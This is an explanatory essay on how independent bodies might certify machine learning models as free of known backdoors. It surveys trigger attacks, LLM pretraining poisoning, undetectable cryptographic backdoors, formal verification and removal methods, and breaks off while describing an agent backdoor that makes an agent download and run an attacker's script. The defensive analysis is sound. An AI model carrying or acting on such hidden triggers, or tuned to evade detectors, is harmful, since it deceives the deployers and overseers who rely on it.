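# Independent certification of machine learning models as free of known backdoors

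## Backdoors in trained models and the idea of a certificate

A machine learning model learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that someone has deliberately put into a model and that stays hidden until the input contains a trigger, such as a sticker in a photograph or a phrase in a question. Without the trigger, the model works as its maker promised. Organisations that use models made by others can rarely check for backdoors themselves, so one proposal is for independent bodies to do it. These bodies would train models that they know to be clean, compare other people's models with them, and certify the ones that pass.

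### How a backdoored model passes its tests

The models at issue are neural networks. A network takes its input as a list of numbers, sends them through layers of simple arithmetic and returns another list, for instance one score for each kind of road sign. The arithmetic contains adjustable numbers, the weights, and a large network has millions or billions of them. Training means finding good values for the weights. The developer collects examples whose right answers somebody already knows, measures how far the network's answers lie from those (the loss), and lets an algorithm nudge the weights again and again until the loss is small. In symbols, with examples $x_i$, right answers $z_i$, weights $\Theta$ and network $F_\Theta$, the developer looks for

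$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_i \mathcal{L}(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i).$$

Nobody writes a rule for recognising a stop sign. Whatever rule the network has learned is spread across its weights, and nobody can read it directly from them.

Customers judge a model by its accuracy on a validation set, which they withhold from the developer, and accept the model if that accuracy reaches an agreed figure, $a^*$. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which introduced backdoor attacks on image classifiers, sets out two requirements for a malicious trainer to deceive such a customer. The delivered weights must reach $a^*$ on the validation set, and the model must answer differently from an honest one on inputs $x$ that have a secret property, the trigger, written $\mathcal{P}(x) = 1$. These requirements conflict only if the validation set contains triggered inputs, and a customer who does not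 know the trigger has no reason to include any.

Their main experiment used 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs, which the model had to sort into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The backdoored version learned, alongside its proper job, to read a stop sign as a speed limit if the sign carried a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. On ordinary pictures it scored 89.3% on average, against 90.0% for the honest model. On stop signs with the square it gave the wrong answer 90.3% of the time. That second figure is the attack success rate: the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor produces its intended behaviour. Two other stickers, a bomb and a flower, reached 94.2% and 93.7%. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model reported a speed limit with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

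However, the averages hide a drop in accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 76.3%, in the version with the bomb sticker. A customer who compared it with an honest model class by class could have noticed the drop, but one who holds only the delivered model would probably conclude that speed-limit signs are hard to classify. This is a small argument for reference models, which a certifier trains under its own control as a standard of comparison. The argument is small because the flower version showed no comparable drop. Its speed-limit accuracy was 84.7%, and its overall average was slightly above the honest model's.

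In text, the trigger can be a phrase. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. It describes a language model that answers the user's question correctly and then, if the prompt contains the trigger phrase, shifts to advertising a product that does not exist. The model composed new advertisements to suit the question, rather than only reciting those from its training. Because the answer is right, a test that marks answers as right or wrong might well pass this model even with the trigger phrase in the prompt.

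The words "on purpose" in the definition are important but cause difficulty, because models also pick up shortcuts by accident. A model whose training images show cows only on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker who finds the shortcut can exploit it much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such a weakness a natural trojan, and report that false positives of this sort were a persistent problem for the programme's detectors. A certifier who finds one has found a real fault, but not evidence that anyone planted it.

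### Where backdoors enter, and who is exposed

An attacker can plant a backdoor by slipping examples into the training data that tie the trigger to the wrong answer. Someone who has the finished model can alter the weights directly. An attacker can also build a backdoor into the architecture, the plan of the network's layers. Reese and colleagues largely set this third method aside, reasoning that a buyer can compare the plan with well-known published designs and ask about any deviation.

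The fourth place is the code around the model. Before a network runs on a particular chip, a program called a compiler usually translates it into instructions for that chip. *ImpNet* (2022) demonstrates a backdoor inserted at this stage. A certifier who examined the developer's weights could then correctly find no backdoor in them, even though the compiled version on the deployer's machine responds to a trigger.

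Some organisations are exposed to backdoors because they pay another company to train a model for them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) uses the example of a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) uses the example of the US tax authority, which receives a model that spots fraudulent filings with 90% accuracy but also lets its maker control its output. Other organisations download a published model and adapt it, which saves most of the cost of training. Vassilev, of the US standards agency NIST, warns that open models create an opportunity for backdoors.

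Adapting a backdoored model to a new task does not reliably remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues took their US sign detector, with a backdoor that made it misread signs at random, and retrained its last layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user would. The Swedish model scored 74.9% on ordinary signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of its backdoor-free counterpart, so the user would have had no reason to suspect it. With the trigger in the picture, its accuracy dropped to 61.6%, which shows that the backdoor was weaker but still present. *ServeGuard* (2026) starts from the complaint that the supply chain for weights gives neither users nor regulators a way to check what the weights contain.

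People have seen very few backdoors outside laboratories. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are not turning up in the wild at present, and that their detectors found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems when tried on models from public repositories. They rightly warn against taking this as a guarantee, since imperfect detectors can miss backdoors. People have found cruder attacks in repositories, where some model files contain malicious code that runs on the computer of whoever opens them. Scanners for malicious code address that problem but not backdoors, because a backdoor in the weights consists of numbers that look like any other weights, so a file free of malicious code can still hold a model that misreads stop signs.

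### From a test to a certificate

In the proposal, the developer trains the model, the certifier examines it, and the deployer relies on the certificate when putting it to use. Certification means that an independent body examines something against written requirements and attests that it meets them. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps* and Resaro's *AI Assurance Forum Report* both describe it in roughly these terms. Accreditation is a formal finding, by a body above the certifier, that a certifier or laboratory is competent and impartial. For instance, the Dutch Accreditation Council has accredited the testing company DEKRA to assess certain biometric AI systems, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

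A certifier's test can make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of backdoored models that the test passes as clean, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean models that it rejects. If a test passes four of 50 backdoored models and rejects five of 50 clean ones, its miss rate is 8% and its false alarm rate is 10%. Misses harm deployers, and false alarms harm honest developers. The attack success rate measures how often a backdoor works on triggered inputs, not how well a test detects it, so a backdoor with a 99% success rate may be easy or hard to find.

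With these terms the proposal comes to six steps:

1. The certifier writes down the list of attacks that the certificate will cover, by type of trigger and by place of entry. A backdoor counts as known if it belongs to this list and the certifier has measured how often its test errs on that kind of attack.
2. It trains reference models, some of them clean and others with backdoors from the list. Together they form the reference pool.
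3. It examines the candidate model and compares it with the pool.
4. It decides by a pass mark that it set beforehand on the pool, where it knows the right verdicts.
5. If the model passes, it issues a certificate that names the exact model, the list of attacks and the error rates.
6. It keeps watch for new attacks and for changes to the model, and withdraws the certificate when the old verdict no longer holds.

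The first step covers only known backdoors because no test can support a certificate that a model is free of all backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* and *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* both deal with backdoors that nobody can detect without breaking standard cryptography.

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) develops a procedure similar to steps two to four. A consumer protection authority orders a model, like any other customer, from a company that trains models for a fee. The authority supplies the data and knows the training recipe, which it also uses to train a small pool of models on its own trusted machines. Some of these models contain a backdoor. The others are clean and differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. If the delivered model lies too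 far from the clean ones, the authority concludes that the company has tampered with it. The pool has fewer than 30 models, whereas two earlier detectors that also learned from pools needed more than 1,000.

The researchers assume that the authority cannot check a model by retraining it and comparing the weights, because parallel computation and small numerical effects make two honest runs of the same recipe come out differently, and a company could suppress the differences only at high cost, if at all. A dishonest company can hide a backdoor within that variation, so the clean half of the pool is used to measure how much honest runs differ.

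They target semantic backdoors, in which natural content of the input, such as a car with racing stripes or a car in front of a striped wall, acts as the trigger. They would have the authority also run existing detectors for triggers that consist of an added pattern. All of their work concerns image classifiers.

Mystery shopping falls short of a certificate, however, because it tests a company on a job that the authority devised. A company that backdoored only the models of selected customers would pass, and so would one that recognised the authority's order and supplied a clean model. A deployer wants to know about one particular model, which the developer may well have finished months ago. To build a comparable pool for that model, the certifier would need the developer's training data and recipe, which a commercial developer may not want to share. The method assumes access to both, and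 this is probably the largest practical condition on the proposal.

The call for a certifier has some official backing. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have "a dedicated 'AI Red Team' or a certification body" test models rigorously before deployment in critical systems. A red team attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find weak points. It can work in-house and report to its own management, whereas a certification body has to convince outsiders, so the two are rather different institutions. The recommendation doesn't include a specific test or pass mark. A few lines earlier, the paper reports that traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible for today's large language models. A certifier starting now could presumably do its best work on smaller, specialised models.

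### What certifiers offer today

As of October 2026, no organization was publicly known to certify models as free of known backdoors. A small or confidential service could exist, but the certificates that companies openly advertise cover other things.

The British Standards Institution (BSI), for example, has launched three schemes. The first assesses high-risk biometric systems under EU law. The second tests applications built on language models for correct answers, factual consistency, relevance, toxicity and the quality of their summaries. The third assesses how well a company manages the risks of a particular product. Biometric Update surveys these schemes and the services of DEKRA, SGS, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland without mentioning backdoors. BSI's language-model test is the closest in form to a backdoor certificate because it examines a finished application, but it is still a performance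 test. The model with the hidden advertisements could pass it if no tester happened to type the trigger phrase.

TÜV AUSTRIA's *Trusted AI* describes a certificate for individual applications, with audit categories that include fundamental rights and data minimisation. TÜV AUSTRIA also says that the certificate confirms robustness and safety for a defined purpose. An auditor could reasonably include a search for backdoor triggers in an assessment of either property, but a deployer cannot infer from the word "robust" on a certificate that anyone has done such a search.

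Management-system certificates are further from certifying that a model is free of known backdoors. Nemko's *AI Trust Mark, Testing & Independent Assurance* explains that ISO 42001 certification covers an organisation's overall system for managing AI, while Nemko's own Trust Mark covers a specific AI system. The French testing laboratory LNE certifies a company's processes for developing AI, as described in its *Certification of processes for AI*. Good processes make some attacks less likely, but they give little assurance about components the company bought or downloaded. A firm with an impeccable management system can still unknowingly put a backdoored sign detector into its product.

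One commercial tool, described in Mithril Security's *AICert v1.0*, produces a cryptographic record of the data and code that went into a model. The company claims that this makes it harder to insert a backdoor into the weights. The claim is plausible for tampering after training, because the altered weights would no longer match the record. But if the training data already contained poisoned examples, the record would list that data accurately and the model would still have the backdoor.

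## What "free of known backdoors" can mean

A certifier who writes "free of known backdoors" on a certificate could mean any of four things:

- none of the triggers in a catalogue works on the model;
- the model contains no backdoor from a list of attack families;
- the certifier ran a list of detection methods and found nothing;
- the model contains no backdoor at all.

A deployer in a hurry will probably read the phrase as a promise that the model has no backdoor. Cryptographers have given strong reasons to think that nobody can verify this by examining a finished model from an untrusted developer. The claim about attack families is weaker, but a certifier can quantify it.

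### From a catalogue of triggers to a list of families

Checking a model against a catalogue of triggers takes little compute. The certifier adds each trigger to some ordinary inputs and measures the attack success rate. An attacker can evade this check by choosing a trigger that isn't in the catalogue, and the check can also miss a catalogued trigger if the tester applies it wrongly. Reese and colleagues describe TrojAI models whose triggers worked only on one class of traffic sign, in one position or in one colour. For the class-specific triggers, the evaluation team also trained the model on other signs that carried the same patch but kept their correct labels, so the model learned to ignore the patch on those signs. A tester who put the patch on one of them would see a correct answer.

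A certifier can easily make a true claim that the listed methods found nothing, because the claim only records what the certifier did. It would be true even if the methods were useless on the model in question. This can easily happen, since Reese and colleagues found that a detection technique that works on image models often fails on language models. The claim doesn't include how often the methods miss a backdoor that is there.

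Supplying that number gives the claim about families. Write $A_1, \dots, A_k$ for the families on the list. Each family is a recipe for making backdoored models, with a range for everything the attacker can vary: the size, colour and position of the trigger, its effect, the way the attacker plants it, and the lowest attack success rate that still counts. Random choices within those ranges produce a random backdoored model $M$. If $T$ is the certifier's test, its miss rate on family $A_j$ is

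$$m_j = \Pr_{M \sim A_j}\left[\,T(M) = \text{pass}\,\right].$$

The certifier then claims that the candidate passed $T$ and that, with confidence $1-\delta$,

$$m_j \le \beta_j \quad \text{for every } j = 1, \dots, k,$$

with the bounds $\beta_j$ and the confidence printed on the certificate. The confidence level is there because the certifier can only estimate $m_j$, by running the test on fresh models from the family. Suppose the test catches all 59 of 59 such models. A test that missed more than 5% of the family would manage this less than 5% of the time, since $0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$. The certifier can therefore state a bound of 5% for that family at 95% confidence. (If the confidence is to cover several families at once, it needs somewhat more models for each.)

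These bounds describe the test rather than the model being tested. A miss rate of 5% does not mean that a certified model has a 5% chance of containing a backdoor, because that chance also depends on the share of submitted models that are backdoored.

The TrojAI rounds show what the list could contain. For image classifiers, the evaluation team used coloured polygons, placed on the traffic sign or in the background, and colour filters over the whole picture, such as a sepia tone. In object detectors, which draw boxes around the things they recognise, a trigger could delete a box, add one, move one or change its label. In language models, the triggers were words and short phrases. An image model could contain up to four triggers, so the recipe for a family also has to specify how many a model may have.

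### Why a backdoor can look like bad training

Reese and colleagues point out that a trojan is hard to recognise by behaviour alone. If a network keeps misreading one kind of sign, the cause may be a backdoor or just bad training. The research teams in TrojAI had to build filters to remove false alarms, which were often ordinary classification errors.

The evaluation team tried to reduce the confusion by making its models as accurate as possible. It also made them fairly robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered after training to make a model err. It excluded models that missed the required accuracy from the test sets. A certifier, however, must judge whatever model the developer submits. A mediocre model is therefore likely to be harder to certify than a good one, even if both are clean.

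Careful training may also cause false alarms. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory examined clean models that TrojAI detectors commonly mistook for backdoored ones. These models tended to have had more adversarial training, in which the developer trains a model on deliberately altered inputs to make it robust. In one round, half of the commonly mistaken models came from one of the 11 training datasets. The patterns did not hold in every round, and the researchers did not establish what caused them. But a certifier that set its pass mark using models without adversarial training might well reject models from honest developers who had taken extra precautions.

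The same laboratory tested whether clean models contain weaknesses as strong as planted triggers. The researchers optimised patches to make traffic-sign models misread the signs carrying them. Among patches covering 5–15% of the sign, about the size of the planted triggers, none exceeded an 80% success rate, excluding those that overlapped with a planted trigger's classes. The planted triggers worked almost every time. A certifier could therefore set a minimum success rate that separates most planted triggers from accidental ones, at least for models like these. The certifier would also need to limit patch size, because patches covering half of the sign or more had high success rates on both clean and backdoored models.

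### Cases that strain the definition

A natural trojan can expose the deployer as badly as a backdoor can. Reese and colleagues imagine a model that labels aerial photographs and has learned to associate playing fields with schools. An adversary could then get the model to label a military base a school by building a football pitch on it. A certifier should refuse the certificate if it finds any weakness within the list's limits on trigger size and success rate, whatever the weakness's origin.

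A dishonest developer could also produce the football-pitch behaviour deliberately, by picking training photographs in which pitches appear only beside schools. The behaviour would then be a semantic backdoor, and the finished model might be no different from one trained by an honest but careless developer. A catalogue of stickers would not help the certifier, but the certifier can still put semantic backdoors on the list if it can make examples of them, as Berta and colleagues did for image classifiers. The certificate then covers only the kinds of content in those examples.

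Adversarial examples exist in nearly every classifier, so a certifier who counted them as backdoors could certify almost none. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* distinguishes the two by who can exploit them. Anyone can search for a natural adversarial example, but making a backdoored input requires a secret key that only the malicious trainer and associates hold. A backdoor can also work with a much smaller change to the input, of order $d^{\epsilon}$ for a small $\epsilon$, compared with about $\sqrt{d}$ for natural adversarial examples, where $d$ is the number of values in the input. The distinction makes sense, but a certifier can't tell from the weights whether anyone holds a key.

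The developer's purpose is also invisible. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, construct a backdoor that can also serve as proof of ownership. The trainer keeps a secret vector, and anyone shown the vector can confirm who trained the model by running it on two inputs. Developers use marks of this kind, called watermarks, to prove that a copied model is theirs. Under the definition of a backdoor as a hidden behaviour that someone put in on purpose, this watermark counts as a backdoor. It can also be misused, because the same vector lets its holder craft inputs that the model wrongly treats as alike.

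It is probably sensible for the developer to declare the watermark and for the certificate to mention it. The same goes for any other triggered behaviour the developer admits to, such as a test mode that a special phrase switches on. Once declared, the behaviour is no longer hidden from the deployer, so it is no longer a backdoor in the strict sense. But the certifier still has to check that the phrase does only what the developer says, because a dishonest developer could declare a harmless trigger to explain away an alarm caused by a harmful one.

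New variants of a listed family are likely to be the most common difficulty. TrojAI's early language-model triggers made the model produce a fixed response word for word. The attacked model had seen "mercury laboratory thermometer" so often in training that it would complete the phrase when given only "mercury", so detectors found such triggers very easily. The evaluation team then kept exact trigger phrases but changed the effect, so that the model composed a new advertisement each time. Both kinds are phrase triggers, but a deployer can infer little about the second from a miss rate measured on the first. Replacing plain polygons with textured ones similarly made image triggers harder to reconstruct. The certificate should therefore define a family by the ranges in the recipe. A variant outside those ranges is a new family, and the certificate doesn't cover it until someone has measured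 how well the test detects it.

### A strict proof of absence, on a small scale

For one narrow family of triggers, researchers have proved that none works, rather than only measuring how often detection misses one. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) considers small rectangular patches that replace the same part of every image with the same pixels. Given a trigger size, a target label and a success rate $\theta$, the method tries to prove that no patch of that size, whatever its pixel values and position, makes the network give the target label on at least a fraction $\theta$ of images.

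The method has two layers. The inner one takes a set of $K$ images and goes through every position for the patch. At each position, it lets the patch's pixels take any allowed value and calculates limits on what the network could output. These limits are deliberately wider than the network's true range of outputs, so if they still rule out the target label for the set as a whole, no patch can make the network assign that label to all $K$ images. Because the limits are wider than necessary, the calculation is sometimes inconclusive.

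The outer layer extends this result to images in general. If some patch had a success rate of at least $\theta$, it would fool the network on all $K$ randomly drawn images with probability at least $\theta^K$. The share of random sets on which no patch succeeds could then be at most $1-\theta^K$, which is about 41% for $\theta = 0.9$ and $K = 5$. The method keeps drawing sets, and if clearly more than 41% of them prove safe, it concludes that no such patch exists. For one small network, this took 95 sets for the label 0 and 188 for the label 2, with the allowed statistical error rates set at 1%. The conclusion thus combines a proof about each set with a statistical inference about all images of the same kind.

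Pham and Sun tried this with 3-by-3-pixel patches on networks that read handwritten digits in 28-by-28-pixel grey images. They ran the inner check on 51 networks for each of the ten labels, and it succeeded in 455 of 510 cases. But each success showed only that no patch fooled every image in a fixed set of at most 100, so the check could succeed even if a patch fooled 99 out of 100 images.

In tests on six small networks, the full method at its best setting cleared three for all ten labels and a fourth for nine. The largest of the three fully cleared networks has about 50,000 weights, going by its layer sizes, while TrojAI models had up to nine billion. Checking that network took nearly six hours on a 16-core computer.

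Unlike a measured miss rate, a strict proof covers every patch of the given size, including ones no attacker has thought of, whether or not anyone planted them. But the proof can also fail on models that nobody backdoored. Pham and Sun found triggers for two labels that worked at least 80% of the time in a network they had trained on clean data. This is less reassuring than the TrojAI traffic-sign result, where accidental patches succeeded less than 80% of the time, although Pham and Sun's digit network was tiny.

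The proof does not cover colour filters or triggers that vary arbitrarily from image to image. Pham and Sun could extend it to patches that blend into the picture if they knew the blending strength. But they point out that proving a model has no triggers tailored to each image includes, as a special case, proving robustness to adversarial examples, which is already hard. The cryptographic results rely on this kind of backdoor, where the trigger varies with the input.

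### Why nobody can certify the absence of every backdoor

The main argument comes from Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. It has three premises.

A malicious developer who runs the training has much more control than an outsider who only slips a few examples into an honest developer's data.

The certifier has bounded computing power. In the usual formal version, its running time can grow no faster than a fixed power of a security parameter $n$, which the attacker can increase. This allows any test that is practical to run on a large model but excludes trying every possible key.

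This result assumes that some mathematical problem is too hard for such a certifier to solve. The weakest assumption it uses is that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them.

A backdoor is then undetectable if no bounded test can tell the models of the malicious trainer, $\tilde h$, from the models $h$ of an honest one. More exactly, for every such test $T$,

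$$\left|\Pr[T \text{ rejects } h] - \Pr[T \text{ rejects } \tilde h]\right| \le \text{negl}(n),$$

where $\text{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than one over any power of $n$. In a certifier's terms, the miss rate and the false alarm rate must add up to at least 1, less a negligible amount. A test that wrongly rejects 10% of honest models would miss about 90% of the backdoored ones, and the certifier would do as well by rejecting one model in ten at random.

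The paper contains two kinds of theorem, which differ in what the certifier may look at. The black-box theorem concerns a certifier who can only give the model inputs and read its outputs. If one-way functions exist, for every training procedure there is a backdoor that such a certifier cannot detect. This holds for models of any kind and size.

The backdoor is undetectable even to a certifier who can query both the backdoored model and the clean original from which the attacker made it. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the two models differ, except with negligible probability, so querying the clean model adds nothing. Comparing a candidate's outputs with those of a reference model therefore can't by itself rule out this kind of backdoor, because no reference model could resemble the candidate more closely than its own clean original does.

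The paper acknowledges that a certifier who can read the weights may be able to tell that the black-box backdoor is there, since it was not designed to be hidden from someone who inspects the model. Finding an input that triggers it would still be infeasible without the key.

The white-box theorems show that a backdoor can be undetectable to a certifier who has the training data and sees the entire finished model, including all the weights. They cover two kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer between input and output. In the first, called random Fourier features, the hidden layer applies cosine functions with randomly chosen weights. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard in the worst case. Cryptographers rely on similar assumptions for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The second kind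 uses ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, and its proof assumes that it is hard to find a faint sparse pattern in random data.

The theorems limit what a certifier can honestly promise. If the certifier does not control the training, and the model could come from a malicious trainer of the kind the theorems describe, passing a test is no evidence against a backdoor of that kind. None of this shows that any model on the market contains such a backdoor.

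### How far the argument reaches

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box theorems require a single-layer network whose weights come from a known random distribution, a condition that pre-trained models do not meet. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the 2022 work left open whether undetectable backdoors are possible in general models whose weights the certifier can read. Kalavasis and colleagues gave a partly positive answer using indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique for scrambling programs, but the technique remains impractical. Bogdanov and colleagues add that even the honest models in that work must contain scrambled circuits, which would look strange in an ordinary model.

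Bogdanov and colleagues also criticise the lattice-based backdoor of 2022, because an outsider can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than those the key provides. The attacker would have put in a lot of effort for an advantage that others can match. This doesn't affect the proof of undetectability, but it makes the theorem less worrying in practice.

Their own result, from July 2026, extends to deep networks, and its limit on detection holds however much computing power the certifier has. It has three conditions: the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink differences by too much, and the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range. Under these conditions, the distributions of honest and backdoored models are at most $\epsilon$ apart, and $\epsilon$ shrinks as the first layer compresses more. Any test's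 miss rate and false alarm rate must therefore sum to at least $1-\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ were 0.1, a test with a 10% false alarm rate would miss at least 80% of backdoored models.

More computing power doesn't help detection because honest models also contain pairs of distant inputs that the network treats as nearly identical. Nobody can find these pairs efficiently in an honest model, but the malicious trainer has a key for finding them in the backdoored one. The backdoor makes different inputs look alike, which could fool a system that compares faces, but it doesn't let an attacker turn any stop sign into a speed limit. Few developers today would freeze a random compressing first layer, so a certifier could exclude this construction by declining to certify models that have one.

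However, the gap between theory and ordinary models may be closing. Bogdanov and colleagues describe two other recent constructions for image classifiers. One has a proof that bounded tests cannot detect it in pre-trained models, under different assumptions. The other has only experimental support, from withstanding several existing defences. Such experiments show that particular detectors fail, but a better detector could later succeed.

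The argument is also weaker if the attacker controls less than it assumes. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence the model only through the labels of poisoned training data. To plant a backdoor this way, the attacker must supply enough labelled examples for the model to learn which inputs are triggers. Anyone with as many labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training procedure and learn the trigger condition too. If the condition is too hard to learn, the model won't learn it either, and the backdoor won't work. In experiments on four language models with 7–9 billion weights, a backdoor with a learnable secret worked for the attacker, and the defender could reconstruct it. When the secret was cryptographically hard, the backdoor didn't work and the defender couldn't reconstruct it.

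Kaneko's result is about reconstructing a backdoor's trigger condition from triggered examples, not detecting whether a backdoor exists. A certifier examining a new model normally has no such examples, so the result is more useful after an incident, when investigators have collected some inputs that set off the backdoor and want to work out what else would.

Knowing how the model was trained offers a better way around the problem. The white-box backdoors of 2022 require tampering only with the random numbers used in training, and the certifier can't detect the tampering even if the developer hands those numbers over afterwards. But if the certifier supplied the random numbers and could verify that the developer followed the agreed procedure, a malicious trainer would no longer be in control, as the attack assumes. This kind of verification certifies how the developer made the model, and it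 requires far more cooperation from the developer.

A defender can also remove a backdoor without detecting it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. They start from an old trick for repairing unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To find $x + y$, choose a random number $u$ and have the program compute $(x+u) + (y-u)$ in three steps. Each step uses a randomised input, so each goes wrong at most 15% of the time, and a majority vote over many choices of $u$ is almost certainly right. An attacker who corrupted the answer for one particular $x$ and $y$ would gain nothing, because the program is never given that pair.

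The same idea provably works on a model if the true answers have a suitable mathematical structure. The proof covers answers that are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, and a class called Fourier-heavy functions, which includes shallow decision trees. It makes assumptions only about the task, so it holds however maliciously the model was built. For such tasks, a certifier could attest that the cleaned version gives essentially the same answers whether or not the original had a backdoor. However, nobody has shown that recognising traffic signs or answering questions has this structure.

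Simpler forms of cleaning are less dependable. One method adds random noise to the input several times and averages the outputs, which ensures that nearby inputs get similar answers. But a malicious trainer can corrupt the answers for a whole neighbourhood of inputs, which makes the average wrong too. A little further training doesn't reliably help either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves that anyone can convert any network into one of similar size that computes the same function and that further gradient-based training leaves unchanged. In TrojAI's experiments, removal methods reduced the effect of triggers but also lowered accuracy somewhat, and they couldn't guarantee that the model was clean.

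### Who keeps the list

A certificate about listed families is only as good as the list, so it matters who writes the list. A certifier that keeps its own has a reason to keep it short, because every new family costs money to test and may cause paying customers to fail. Developers also have an interest in a short list. It would be safer for a body that doesn't sell certificates to decide what goes on the list, and for each certificate to cite the version used.

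The closest existing precedent is TrojAI, for which a team led by the US standards agency NIST ran the public tests. The programme produced 19,264 models, roughly half of them with trojans. Researchers could download the training models and documentation for each round, while the evaluation team kept the test models on its own server. In the image round of August 2020, for example, the team released 1,104 models for training and kept two further sets of 144. But TrojAI was a research programme with an end date, and a list for certification needs somebody to add to it indefinitely.

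In software security, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue gives each publicly disclosed flaw a number, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. Its entries usually concern particular products, whose makers can repair them. A family of backdoors is a way of attacking many models, so there is no single product to patch once it is published. Common numbering would still let a deployer compare certificates from different certifiers.

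Antivirus companies maintain signatures, which are patterns that identify known malicious files, and update them as new files appear. A catalogue of specific triggers would work in much the same way and have the same weakness. Attackers can alter a malicious file until scanners no longer detect it, and changing the colour of a sticker used as a trigger is even easier. Families defined by ranges are harder to evade, but an attacker who reads the list still learns which kinds of backdoor nobody is testing for.

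That is a real but probably modest risk of publishing the list. Researchers already publish their attacks, so an attacker can find ideas without it. Deployers need the list to know what a certificate covers. Publishing the details of the test is riskier. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* warns that a malicious trainer who knows the size or type of noise that a defence adds to inputs can prepare a backdoor to survive that defence. An attacker could likewise prepare a backdoor to evade a detector if its exact settings and test models were public.

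The certifier can publish the families, the recipes and the error rates while withholding the models it used to measure those rates. It should also limit how often a developer may resubmit. TrojAI limited how often teams could enter its tests, mainly to avoid overloading its servers. A certifier has a stronger reason, since a dishonest developer with unlimited attempts could keep adjusting a backdoor until the model passed.

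## What makes a reference model clean

The proposal depends on reference models that the certifier knows to be clean. A certifier who calls a model clean could be claiming that:

- nobody who trained it meant to give it a backdoor;
- the certifier controlled the data and the training process, and kept a record of both;
- independent teams, with their own data and tools, trained models that behave the same way.

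In most experiments on backdoors, researchers call a model clean if they did not deliberately tamper with it. The model may still have a backdoor that came from somewhere else.

### Why good intentions are not enough

Labels based on how a model was meant to be trained can be wrong in both directions. In an early TrojAI round, NIST found that a software bug had left four models labelled "poisoned" without a trigger. Two of them were in the test set, so a detector that correctly judged them clean would have lost marks. The opposite mistake, a backdoor in a model labelled clean, is worse for a certifier and harder to notice, because nobody has a trigger to test.

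Reese and colleagues accept that a model can end up with a trojan even if an organisation trains it in-house under controlled conditions. Modern systems need so much data that nobody can check every example, and some of it comes from the internet, where anyone can publish.

Researchers used to measure how much poisoned text an attacker would have to publish as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look fairly safe. A model with 13 billion weights might train on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and an attacker would need about 155,000 documents of typical length to control 0.1% of that.

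Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on about 20 tokens of text per weight. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the amount of clean text. They trained each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, making 72 models in total.

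The researchers tested a simple backdoor meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. To measure success, the researchers gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

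"Near-constant" is a fair description, although results differ more between model sizes at 250 documents than at 500. The charts in Anthropic's account of the study show a rise of about 240 for the smallest model and 400 or more for the others.

The study also has limits that matter to a certifier. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach. The researchers tested the models straight after pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from raw text, and not after the post-training that turns it into an assistant. In a separate experiment, where the trigger switched the output from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

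### What happens after pretraining

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a more harmful behaviour and a full course of clean post-training. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of web text, and then turned each into an agent that types commands into a terminal. The trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, and the intended response was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's address.

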